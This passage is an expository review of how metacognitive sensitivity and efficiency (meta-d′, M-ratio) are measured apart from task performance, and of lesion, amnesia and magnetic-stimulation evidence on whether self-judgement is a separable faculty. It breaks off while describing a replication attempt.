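# Metacognition as a faculty separable from task performance

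## How self-judgement is measured apart from performance

Metacognition is what people know about their own mental processes and how they judge them. Experimental psychologists mostly study one narrow form of it, in which a person answers a question and then indicates how sure they are that the answer is right. The psychologist Henmon wrote in 1911 that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole, yet "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, find that later work on perception, memory and decision-making largely supports this remark.

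It is not clear whether the ability to judge one's own answers is a separate faculty that can get better or worse while the answers stay just as good. Researchers have looked for such a faculty in patients with brain damage, in healthy people whose frontal lobes they briefly disturbed with magnetic pulses, in monkeys and rats, and recently in language models. The question also matters to engineers, who might want to build a capable AI system without self-monitoring, or with the monitoring in a separate component.

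Three claims about self-judgement need separate evidence. Separability means that self-judgement can fail while performance survives. Unity means that self-judgement is a single faculty, so people who are good at judging their own eyesight are also good at judging their own memory. Dispensability means that a capable system can do without self-judgement. A person might lose the ability to tell their good perceptual decisions from their bad ones and still know when their memory is failing, which would support separability and count against unity. Another person might score normally on several hundred short, unrelated laboratory trials with no sense of when they are wrong, yet do badly at work in which they must decide when to check, ask for help or stop, which would support separability and count against dispensability.

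The usual evidence that two abilities are separable is a dissociation, in which one changes while the other does not. For example, a patient's confidence ratings might no longer indicate which answers are right, while the answers stay as accurate as before. But a single dissociation may only show that the impaired ability is more fragile. If rating confidence takes more effort than choosing an answer, general fatigue could spoil the ratings first, even without a separate faculty. A double dissociation rules out this explanation by adding the reverse case, in which performance drops and self-judgement holds up. This reverse case is hard to define, however. As performance falls towards guessing, the best possible self-judgement falls too, because nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Researchers therefore need a measure of self-judgement that accounts for how good the performance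 was, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

### Sensitivity, bias and efficiency

The standard trial has two steps, a task and then a judgement of confidence in the answer. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) reanalysed data from an experiment in which volunteers saw two brief displays of six striped patches each. One patch, in one of the displays, had a higher contrast than the rest. Volunteers picked the display that contained it, then rated their confidence in that choice from one to six. Each volunteer did this 600 times and got no feedback on their results until the end. First-order performance here is the share of correct choices. Some experimenters measure confidence with a bet instead of a rating.

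Fleming and Lau distinguish three aspects of confidence ratings. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their errors. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to be more or less confident overall, regardless of accuracy. A person who modestly rates every answer as a guess has a strong bias, and their ratings carry no information about which answers were wrong, but they may still be able to tell. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to how well the person does the task. Someone who takes an easy test and then a hard one will nearly always show lower sensitivity on the hard one, but their efficiency could be the same on both.

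### Signal detection theory and d′

Researchers separate self-judgement from performance using signal detection theory, a model of how people distinguish two kinds of stimulus under noise. Suppose the stimulus is either A or B. On each trial it produces internal evidence, a number that tends to be low for A and high for B but varies randomly between trials. Over many trials the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for each stimulus. The subject answers "B" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the subject can only guess.

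Two proportions suffice to estimate it. Let h be the share of B trials on which the subject answers "B" (hits), and f the share of A trials on which the subject wrongly answers "B" (false alarms). Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. A subject who gets 75% right on each stimulus has h = 0.75 and f = 0.25, so d′ = 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35.

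Unlike percent correct, d′ does not depend on where the subject puts the criterion. Someone with the same d′ of 1.35 who leans heavily towards "B" might have 90% hits and 47% false alarms. Their overall accuracy falls to about 71%, although they see the stimuli just as well. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) points out that when a proportion is close to 0 or 1, a small error in measuring it produces a large error in z, and hence in d′.

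### Why simple correlations mislead

Hit rates and false-alarm rates can also be calculated for a subject's judgements of their own answers. Judging the stimulus is the type 1 task, and judging one's own answer is the type 2 task. The type 2 hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that the subject calls "sure", and the type 2 false-alarm rate, F, is the share of errors that the subject calls "sure". A subject with any metacognitive sensitivity has a higher H than F.

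Researchers have long summarised the relation between confidence and accuracy with an ordinary correlation across trials. Phi is the Pearson correlation between the two, and gamma, the usual choice in memory research, is a rank correlation. Both change with bias, which is how readily a judge says it is sure. In the signal detection model, an ideal judge bases its confidence on exactly the evidence it used for the answer. If such a judge has a d′ of 1.35 and calls half of its correct answers sure, phi is 0.27 and gamma is 0.62. If it calls 90% of them sure, with the same d′, phi falls to 0.20 and gamma to 0.52.

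Applying the formula for d′ to the type 2 rates, z(H) − z(F), does not help much, since the cautious judge scores 0.87 and the bold one 0.63. The formula is valid only if the evidence on correct trials and the evidence on errors form two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau cite a proof that this is impossible if the evidence from the stimuli themselves forms two such curves.

A better option is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic, or type 2 AUC. With a confidence scale of several steps, the researcher splits the ratings into "sure" and "unsure" at each step in turn. For every split, the researcher plots the share of correct answers called sure (H) against the share of errors called sure (F), then measures the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information about accuracy. In theory this removes the effect of bias, but the measure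 still depends on performance. If an ideal judge calls half of its correct answers sure, it also calls 38% of its errors sure at 60% accuracy, 19% at 75%, and under 4% at 90%, even though only the task has become easier. A lower type 2 AUC in a patient who also does the task less well therefore doesn't show that the patient's self-judgement is worse.

### From confidence ratings to meta-d′

Performance determines how good an ideal judge's confidence can be. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) used this relationship to work backwards from a subject's confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce them. This value is called meta-d′.

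The steps are easiest to follow in the symmetrical case, where the subject is equally accurate on both stimuli and equally ready to be sure about either. The zero of the evidence scale is midway between the two curves, so A centres on −d′/2 and B on +d′/2. The ideal judge answers "B" when the evidence is above zero and "A" when it is below. It says "sure" when the evidence is more than a distance k from zero in either direction. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which gives the share of the curve below a given point.

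On a B trial the answer is correct if the evidence is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/2). It is correct and sure if the evidence is above k, with probability Φ(d′/2 − k). The type 2 hit rate is the second divided by the first. An error on a B trial has probability Φ(−d′/2), and an error that the judge is sure about, with the evidence below −k, has probability Φ(−d′/2 − k). By symmetry the A trials give the same values. So

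H = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2).

These are special cases of the general formulas in Barrett and colleagues, which allow for a lopsided criterion and unequal confidence thresholds.

The subject has 75% accuracy and a d′ of 1.35. An ideal judge with the same d′ who is sure of half of its correct answers must have Φ(0.67 − k) = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so k is about 0.99. The probability that it makes an error and is sure of it is then Φ(−0.67 − 0.99), or about 0.048. Dividing this by the error rate of 0.25 gives the benchmark, F = 0.19.

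Suppose that the real subject rates 40% of correct answers and 28% of errors as sure. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that, with a suitable k, gives H = 0.40 and F = 0.28 in the two formulas. Solving for both unknowns gives a meta-d′ of about 0.51 and a k of about 0.96. With these values, H = Φ(0.255 − 0.96)/Φ(0.255) = 0.24/0.60 = 0.40, and F = Φ(−0.255 − 0.96)/Φ(−0.255) = 0.112/0.40 = 0.28. An ideal judge with a d′ of 0.51 would get only 60% of the answers right. This subject gets 75% right, but their confidence ratings are no more informative than those of an ideal judge on a much harder task.

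In a run of 200 trials the comparison looks like this.

| | Correct answers rated sure (of 150) | Errors rated sure (of 50) | Accuracy when sure | Accuracy when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge, d′ = 1.35 | 75 | about 10 | 89% | 65% |
| Subject, meta-d′ = 0.51 | 60 | 14 | 81% | 71% |

The last step is to divide meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio, the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. Here it is 0.51 / 1.35, or about 0.38. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence that the decision used. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence between the decision and the confidence judgement, so by their interpretation this subject has lost 62%. Real data are seldom as symmetric as this example, and with more than two confidence levels no single meta-d′ reproduces every pair of rates exactly, so in practice software searches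 for the best-fitting value.

The comparison accounts for a subject's level of performance. If the task gets easier, d′ rises, the benchmark rises with it, and an ideal judge still scores 1. Barrett and colleagues tested the method on simulated subjects whose confidence was based on a degraded or improved copy of the evidence. Meta-d′ mostly tracked the quality of that copy and stayed stable when the simulated subjects changed their thresholds, though it could become unstable in fairly extreme cases.

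An M-ratio below 1 can result from metacognitive noise, which is random error that affects the confidence judgement but not the decision, or from a threshold for "sure" that varies from trial to trial. Meta-d′ cannot distinguish these causes, as Fleming and Lau acknowledge. Ratios above 1 also occur, and one possible cause is that the subject gets more information between the decision and the rating.

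### Staircases

Before the M-ratio became common, experimenters usually held performance constant, and many still do. They use a staircase, which adjusts the difficulty of the task trial by trial. In the two-down one-up version, the stimulus becomes harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after every error. The difficulty settles where steps in either direction are equally likely, that is, where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half. If p is the chance of a correct answer, p² = 0.5 and p is about 0.71. This is why the volunteers in the striped-patch experiment all ended up at about 71% correct.

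A staircase makes two people's type 2 AUCs comparable by removing the difference in accuracy that would otherwise distort them. However, percent correct then no longer measures ability. Suppose a patient and a healthy volunteer both finish at 71% correct, but the patient needs a patch of 45% contrast to get there and the volunteer only 30%. The patient sees contrast less well, and this deficit appears in the contrast values rather than the percentages. To show that a patient's performance survived an injury, a researcher has to show that the staircase settled at the same difficulty for patients and controls. Any claim of a dissociation from staircase data depends on this comparison, including the claims about patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, the front-most part of the frontal lobe.

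Staircases also distort the measurement of self-judgement. Rahnev and Fleming show why with an extreme case, in which the stimulus is invisible on half the trials, where the subject scores 50%, and obvious on the other half, where the subject scores 100%. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a task of constant medium difficulty, but telling right answers from wrong ones is now easy, since the subject need only say "unsure" whenever there was nothing to see. A staircase mixes difficulties in a milder way. In the data from 31 volunteers, the M-ratio was 0.178 higher when calculated over all the contrasts a person had seen than over that person's most frequent contrast alone, while d′ did not differ significantly. The result held with equal numbers of trials, and the inflation was larger in people whose staircase had varied more.

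A staircase may inflate scores more in one group than in another, so the inflation may not cancel out when groups are compared. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains that patients whose concentration fluctuates may make the staircase vary more than healthy controls do, which would inflate their scores more and could hide a real deficit in self-judgement. Using a single fixed difficulty avoids the inflation but brings back the differences in accuracy that the staircase was there to remove. Guggenmos sees no all-purpose solution and advises including the staircase's variability, or the differences in accuracy, in the statistical analysis.

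### How far the measures can be trusted

For years researchers assumed that the M-ratio is independent of performance and measures a fairly stable trait. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested such assumptions for 17 measures, using six large datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. All six datasets came from two-choice perceptual tasks.

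Rahnev first checked whether the measures respond to self-judgement at all. He took real data and corrupted a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point on correct trials and raising it by one point on errors, and every measure fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials, and to 0.72 at 6%. The table gives his results on the remaining checks for seven of the measures. The first two columns of numbers show how far a measure shifts, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), when the task gets easier or when confidence goes up overall; a good measure would shift little. Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Test–retest reliability is the agreement between scores from different days.

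| Measure, in Rahnev's assessment | Shift with an easier task | Shift with higher confidence | Split-half (100 trials) | Test–retest (400 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 | .88 | .71 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 | .87 | .63 |
| Type 2 AUC | 2.29 | 0.51 | .89 | .73 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | .89 | .71 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 | .87 | .47 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | .85 | .42 |
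| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 | .84 | .29 |

Measures that don't correct for performance shift by more than a standard deviation when the task gets easier. The M-ratio shifts by 0.18 standard deviations in the other direction, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ works distinctly worse than dividing by it. Meta-noise, an estimate of metacognitive noise from an explicit process model of confidence, does about as well as the M-ratio, and so do two ratio measures that Rahnev built from gamma and phi. No measure clearly beat the M-ratio, and Rahnev concludes that it is hard to justify abandoning it as the default, although he expects measures from process models to replace it eventually.

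Reliability is the measures' weaker point. Split-half reliability is high with 100 or more trials, but with 50 trials it averaged only .42 across all the measures. Across days, the M-ratio's reliability was .16 with 50 trials, .23 with 100, .29 with 200 and .42 with 400. Measures that depend on performance are more reliable across days, but perhaps only because performance itself is stable (the reliability of d′ was .84). Rahnev had only one dataset with several days of testing, from 70 people, so the exact across-day values could change with more data.

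Low reliability need not be a problem in an experiment that compares the same people under two conditions. It is a serious problem for the claim that metacognition is a single ability, which researchers usually test by asking whether people with a high M-ratio on one task also have a high M-ratio on another. Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. If both scores have a reliability of .42, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about .42, and with 100 trials per task it would be closer to .23. Rahnev suggests that this may explain some past failures to find a correlation across tasks.

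Guggenmos had earlier examined the M-ratio on a wider range of material from the Confidence Database, including memory tasks, with 1,757 participants left after excluding those with few trials or very poor performance. The M-ratio fell slightly as d′ rose, with a slope of −0.08, compared with −0.17 for meta-d′ minus d′. With fewer than 400 trials, its reliability was .6 or lower. Guggenmos calls this test–retest reliability, but the scores came from two halves of the same session, so it should be compared with Rahnev's split-half value of .85. Rahnev attributes the difference to the mixture of conditions within many of the studies that Guggenmos pooled. Simulations by Guggenmos suggest that reliability depends as much on accuracy as on the number of trials. With 250 trials at 60% correct, the correlation between two simulated sessions was only .2. The M-ratio is therefore least reliable for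 poor performers, which is a problem for research on patients.

The slight fall in the M-ratio with rising d′ could also be real, and correlations alone cannot settle whether it is. Guggenmos notes that people might have to divide limited mental resources between doing a task and monitoring it, so those who put more into the task have less left for monitoring. Or people who are good at a task might also be better at judging themselves, in which case the measure is more distorted than it looks.

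In *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023, in print August 2026) show that the M-ratio can change even when a subject's metacognitive efficiency does not. They simulated subjects under six models of how confidence arises, varying the subjects' d′, their criterion for the answer and their thresholds for confidence. The M-ratio stayed constant under only one model, in which the evidence for confidence is a fresh sample, independent of the evidence for the choice and drawn from a truncated normal distribution. Under each of the other five, it changed at some settings. With settings fitted to real data, the distortion ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model.

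Nobody knows which model describes people correctly, so a difference in M-ratio between two groups is ambiguous whenever the groups also differ in d′, criterion or general level of confidence. The difference is much easier to interpret when the groups match on all three. Rahnev's results are somewhat reassuring, since M-ratio changed only a little with any of these in real perceptual data, but his test of the criterion had only ten participants.

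Most of these measures also assume a task with exactly two possible answers. This is one reason meta-d′ may not transfer to language models, whose answers are often open-ended. Newer measures from information theory do not assume a particular shape for the noise and suit a wider variety of tasks. *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, by Knecht, Franz and Meyen, sets out to compare these with the M-ratio on the same set of tests that Rahnev used.

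## Patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex

Healthy people with more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex tend to give more informative confidence ratings on visual tasks, and activity in the region correlates with how confident they are. These brain-scan correlations can't show that people need the region to judge their own performance, so studying patients who have lost part of it is a better test.

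Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, studied seven patients from a New York University registry whose lesions reached into the anterior prefrontal cortex. Surgeons had removed brain tissue to treat tumours, epilepsy or both. The study compared these patients with 11 others who had had similar operations on the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, and with 19 healthy people. All the patients took the tests at least six months after surgery.

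In the perceptual task, two circles filled with dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and participants chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50, and a staircase procedure changed the difference between the circles by one dot at a time. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the one from the list. Each task had 200 trials. After every choice, participants rated their confidence by sliding a cursor along a scale from 1 to 6. They got no feedback.

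The researchers expected the prefrontal patients to be poor at judging their own decisions about the dots. If the region supports self-judgement in general, these patients should also have been poor at judging their decisions about the words. The table gives group averages, with standard deviations in brackets for the M-ratios.

| | Anterior prefrontal lesions (7) | Temporal lobe lesions (11) | Healthy controls (19) |
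|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 96 | 102 | 112 |
| **Dots** | | | |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Difference between circles, in dots | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.48 |
| Confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| M-ratio | 0.46 (0.28) | 0.84 (0.43) | 0.88 (0.32) |
| **Words** | | | |
| Correct after 0.5 minutes of study | 67.7% | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| Correct after 1 minute | 70.1% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
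| Correct after 1.5 minutes | 71.7% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Confidence after 1 minute | 4.10 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| M-ratio | 1.04 (0.38) | 0.92 (0.36) | 1.09 (0.48) |

The prefrontal patients' M-ratio was about half that of the other groups on the dot task and normal on the word task. Most of the other rows are there to rule out uninteresting explanations for this pattern.

The staircase held accuracy at about 65% in every group by adjusting the difference in dots between the circles. The prefrontal patients needed a difference of 3.70 dots to reach that accuracy and the healthy controls 3.48. These values did not differ significantly, so poor eyesight probably does not explain the patients' low M-ratio. A general shift in confidence does not explain it either, since average ratings were also similar across groups. By contrast, Del Cul and colleagues (2009) reported that patients with prefrontal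 damage gave lower ratings of how visible a stimulus was. The ratings of Fleming's patients were normal on average but no longer closely followed their successes and errors.

The temporal lobe patients had also had brain surgery, and their M-ratio on the dot task did not differ significantly from that of healthy people. An operation, or the illness that led to it, is therefore not enough to produce the deficit. The word task used the same scale and number of trials, and the prefrontal patients' ratings on it were about as informative as they could be, so it is unlikely that they misunderstood the scale or rated carelessly.

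### How much seven patients can show

The difference between prefrontal patients and healthy controls on the dot task was clear (P = 0.001). The temporal lobe patients are a better comparison because they had also lost brain tissue, but the difference from them was borderline (P = 0.059 on the standard test and P = 0.044 on a test based on ranks). The gap between the two tasks was also larger in the prefrontal patients than in the healthy controls (P = 0.010), but Fleming and colleagues did not test this against the temporal lobe patients.

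The difference between an M-ratio of 0.88 and one of 0.46 corresponds to few trials. If two people each get 130 of 200 dot trials right and say they are sure of half of their correct answers, the formulas for an ideal judge imply that the person with an M-ratio of 0.88 would also be sure of about 24 of their 70 errors, and the person with an M-ratio of 0.46 would be sure of about 29. Chance alone would shift such a count by about four from one session to the next. A single patient's score is therefore weak evidence, and the result depends on the group average.

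Individual scores overlapped between the groups. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations imply that a randomly chosen prefrontal patient would outscore a randomly chosen healthy person about one time in six and a temporal lobe patient about one time in four. Fleming and colleagues excluded one further healthy participant, whose meta-d′ on the dot task was negative, because they could not take the logarithm of a negative ratio. This was presumably the worst score among the controls. Including a score just below zero would have lowered the healthy average only slightly, from 0.88 to about 0.83.

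The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that performance survived. With seven patients and 19 controls, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. For the dot task, that is roughly 1.2 dots, or a third of the average difference between the circles. So the patients could have been noticeably worse at comparing dots without the difference reaching significance. On the word task, they scored about four points below healthy people after the longest study time, and this difference was not significant either.

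Lesion size varied widely in the prefrontal group. The median was 49.6 cubic centimetres but the mean was 98.1, so one or more patients must have lost far more tissue than the rest. The temporal lobe lesions were more uniform, with a median of 44.6 and a mean of 41.0. The average IQ of healthy controls was 16 points higher than that of the prefrontal patients. When Fleming and colleagues adjusted for IQ, sex and lesion volume together, the effect on the dot task remained (P = 0.011). IQ predicted task performance but not M-ratio, which is somewhat reassuring, although such adjustments are of limited use with so few patients.

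It is also uncertain whether damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex itself caused the metacognitive impairment. The lesions were mostly on the right side, but they extended into other prefrontal areas, and several reached the white matter, the fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. The researchers think lost grey matter and lost connections most likely both contributed. They could not compare the inner and outer parts of the anterior prefrontal cortex because the lesions varied so much in position.

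Some of the study's flaws would make a deficit harder to detect. For instance, the staircase may have inflated the patients' M-ratio if their attention wandered. The word task is harder to interpret, because every group had a lower M-ratio for dots than for words, including the healthy controls (0.88 against 1.09). Dot decisions may therefore be harder to judge, and a single self-judgement system with slight damage might work for words but not for dots. Fleming and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it unlikely, since both tasks required the same kind of rating after the same kind of choice.

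The researchers say that nobody has yet shown a double dissociation, which would require other patients who judge their memory badly but their perception well. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, might produce this pattern. The researchers cite a lesion study in which parietal damage altered patients' confidence in their memories but not their memory performance. However, nobody in that study did both memory and perception tasks. The prefrontal patients took the tests 2.2 years after their operations on average, so they may also have had trouble judging their memory at first and then recovered.

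Even if the deficit is real, it could have more than one cause. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the region may represent confidence explicitly, or that it may keep a person's standards for "sure" and "unsure" steady over many trials. A low M-ratio is consistent with either explanation.

### Patients who kept their self-judgement after surgery

Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018), in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection*, reported the opposite result in a French study of ten patients who had had surgery for diffuse low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Nine had lost the whole of the right anterior prefrontal cortex. The tenth, PR, had lost the region on both sides in an operation that removed about 200 cubic centimetres of prefrontal tissue, four times the median lesion size in Fleming's prefrontal group.

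The patients made perceptual decisions and rated their confidence, and the researchers measured how well confidence matched accuracy from trial to trial. According to Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal Resection*, all the patients, including PR, scored in the normal range on every test. None had a lasting intellectual disorder, and all had gone back to their usual work and social lives.

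Patients can score in the normal range and still do worse on average than healthy people. In Fleming's healthy group, the M-ratio on the dot task averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a normal range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would run from 0.24 to 1.52. The average prefrontal patient in New York, at 0.46, would fall inside that range. If the French controls varied as much, the French patients could have been somewhat impaired and still counted as normal.

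Lemaitre and her co-authors instead favour the explanation that a low-grade glioma grows slowly enough for the brain to move functions elsewhere before surgery, whereas a stroke destroys tissue at once. One patient with this kind of tumour could still speak after surgeons removed Broca's area, which is important for speech. This explanation fits the French result well, but it does not clearly explain why the New York patients were different. They had not had strokes either, and their tumours and epilepsy may also have developed over years. Fleming and colleagues do not break down the results by cause.

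Low statistical power explains the conflicting results better than a difference between the tasks does, because both groups of researchers asked for confidence in perceptual decisions. Fleming and colleagues found a difference of about 1.35 standard deviations, which a study of nine patients and about 20 controls would detect roughly nine times in ten. But small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, and if the true difference were half as large, such a study would detect it only about one time in three. The two results are compatible if anterior prefrontal damage causes a modest deficit that some patients recover from.

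They are also compatible if the damage that matters lies outside the anterior prefrontal cortex. Ng, Herbet and colleagues found some support for this during awake brain surgery, in which surgeons electrically stimulate a spot in the brain while the patient performs a task. In some cases, stimulation disrupted the task and the patient did not remember or criticise the mistake. The critical spots were mostly along white-matter pathways that carry information about meaning, including a long bundle that runs from the back of the brain to the frontal lobe. Stimulation acts within seconds, so slow reorganisation of the brain can't mask its effect. But it often also disturbed the patients' understanding of meaning, so these cases do not show self-judgement failing alone.

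Lemaitre's patients weaken the claim about location more than the claim of separability, which does not depend on where the damage is. Still, the best lesion evidence for separability in perception comes from one group of seven people. Other evidence comes from magnetic stimulation in healthy volunteers and lesions in monkeys, both of which let researchers choose where and when to cause the disturbance.

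Later papers often cite the result from New York without these qualifications. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms as Disorders of Distributed Memory Control* (2026) describes damage to the region as producing "selective deficits in metacognitive accuracy" and lists evaluating memories among the region's functions, although Fleming's patients evaluated their memories normally.

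### The feeling of knowing

Memory researchers had linked the frontal lobes to self-judgement long before this by studying a different judgement, the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still be sure of picking it from a list. Participants predict which of their missed answers they will recognise, then take the recognition test, and the researcher compares the predictions with the results.

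Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) reported that patients with frontal lobe lesions made poor feeling-of-knowing predictions although they did not have amnesia. Schnyer, Verfaellie and others (2004) reported a similar deficit. Schnyer, Nicholls and Verfaellie (2005), in *The Role of VMPC in Metamemorial Judgments of Content Retrievability*, take that result to mean that the lower part of the inner (medial) surface of the prefrontal cortex is critical for judging whether one can retrieve something. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) likewise concluded that the medial prefrontal cortex has a critical and selective role in the feeling of knowing.

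Frontal damage may have impaired judgements of memory in one set of patients and spared them in the other because the two sets made different kinds of judgement. Fleming's patients rated an answer they had just given, while the feeling of knowing is a prediction. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, had already proposed that ratings of past answers depend on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex, and that predictions may depend on the medial part. If so, self-judgement divides by timing as well as by subject matter, which is evidence against a single faculty. It is hard to say which division matters more without testing the same patients on both predictions and ratings, for both perception and memory.

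The older studies also control less well for differences in performance, because memory researchers usually score such predictions with gamma. Frontal damage can impair memory itself, and Fleming and colleagues warn that this may have produced some of the apparent deficits in self-judgement.

Poor monitoring can also make memory worse. Participants in *Metacognition and false recognition in patients with frontal lobe lesions* (2004) studied either pictures or words and then took a recognition test that showed only words. New words appeared more than once, so they seemed familiar the second time, and people tended to say wrongly that they had studied them. Healthy people who had studied pictures made fewer of these errors than those who had studied words. Those who had studied pictures seem to have reasoned that they would remember a picture vividly, so a word that was merely familiar must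 be new. Frontal patients made about as many errors whichever they had studied, probably because they did not use this strategy. Answers on this test depend partly on judging one's own memory, whereas on the dot task participants rated their confidence after answering and nothing further depended on the rating, so a faulty rating could not harm performance.

### Poor memory with intact self-judgement

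Some people with amnesia show roughly the reverse pattern. Shimamura and Squire (1986), in *Memory and metamemory*, tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows long-term alcoholism. They also tested patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which can disturb memory temporarily, and four other people with amnesia. In the first experiment, participants ranked general-knowledge questions they had failed to answer by how likely they were to recognise the answer. Only the Korsakoff patients predicted poorly. Korsakoff's syndrome often also involves frontal damage, which fits the results from frontal patients.

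The remaining amnesic patients had poor memories but seemed to judge them normally. General knowledge is a lenient test, though, because people with amnesia often keep what they learned long before and have more trouble with new material. Fleming and colleagues cite several studies of patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who had memory difficulties but could still monitor their learning. Their own temporal lobe patients had normal M-ratios and scored 80 on a standard test of delayed recall, compared with 99 for the healthy controls. These patients are a less convincing example, however, because they did the word-recognition task itself about as well as everyone else.

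Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) note in *Thinking about thinking* that some researchers have found that patients with Alzheimer's disease have better insight into their memory than their performance would suggest, while others have found worse insight.

For memory, there is a rough double dissociation. Frontal patients remember fairly well but predict their memory performance badly, while amnesic patients show the opposite pattern. Because gamma depends on performance, poorer memory in the frontal patients would lower their gamma and exaggerate their deficit in prediction. If the amnesic patients recognised fewer answers, their gamma should have fallen too, which makes their normal predictions more impressive. The evidence from amnesic patients is therefore sounder, and the frontal finding most needs repeating with a measure that takes performance into account.

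## Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex and the failed replication

Few patients have damage to only one part of the prefrontal cortex, and their brains have often had months or years to adapt before researchers test them. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids both problems because researchers can use it on healthy people and its effect wears off. The experimenter holds a coil against the volunteer's head and sends a brief, strong current through it. The current produces a magnetic field, which induces an electric field in the cortex underneath and disturbs the neurons there. Each volunteer can do the same task after real stimulation and after a control treatment, so researchers don't need a matched control group.

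Many experiments on self-judgement use continuous theta-burst stimulation. The coil gives a burst of three pulses 20 milliseconds apart and repeats it five times a second for 20 seconds, for a total of 300 pulses. Over the motor cortex, which controls movement, trains like this make the hand muscles respond less to further pulses for up to about 20 minutes, so researchers infer that the cortex is less active during that time. The volunteer does the task after the pulses have stopped, so that their noise and the facial twitches they can cause don't distract from looking at a faint shape.

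Experimenters also use the hand muscles to set the strength of the pulses. They find the weakest pulse that makes the muscles twitch while the volunteer presses finger and thumb together, then use 80% of that strength. The prefrontal cortex produces no such visible response, so they can't easily check whether the pulses suppressed it. If self-judgement doesn't change after stimulation, self-judgement may not depend on the region, or the pulses may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

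### The original experiment

Rounis and colleagues (2010) stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), the upper outer part of the frontal lobe, just behind the anterior prefrontal cortex. Twenty volunteers received real theta-burst stimulation on both sides of the head in one session and sham stimulation in another. They did a visual task before and after each treatment.

On each trial, a square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of the centre of the screen, followed by a masking pattern that made them hard to see. Volunteers reported which shape was on which side and, at the same time, rated the shapes as "clear" or "unclear" compared with how they usually looked in the experiment. They tried to use the two ratings about equally often. A staircase procedure adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. The ratings measure visibility, which is not quite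 the same as confidence, since a person can feel sure about a shape they barely saw.

After real stimulation, volunteers identified shapes as accurately as before, but they gave lower visibility ratings to shapes they had identified correctly, and their ratings became less informative about which answers were right. Rounis and colleagues measured this loss of information with meta-d′ minus d′, which fell by about 0.4 relative to sham stimulation. In simulated volunteers modelled on these data, d′ stayed at 1.7 while meta-d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.17, so the M-ratio dropped from about 0.92 to 0.68. This drop is smaller than the one in the New York patients with anterior prefrontal damage, but the volunteers in this study were healthy.

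The result soon became standard evidence that the lateral prefrontal cortex is necessary for accurate self-judgement. Fleming and Dolan wrote in 2012 that it confirmed this, although nobody had yet repeated the experiment.

### The attempt to repeat it

Seven years after the original study, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate it in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, using software that Rounis and colleagues had given them. They tested 90 volunteers in five groups. One group received stimulation to the DLPFC on both sides, as in the original, and another to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, on both sides. Two more groups received stimulation to both regions, one on the left side only and the other on the right only. The control group received stimulation to the vertex, the top of the head. Everyone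 did 300 trials before stimulation and 300 after.

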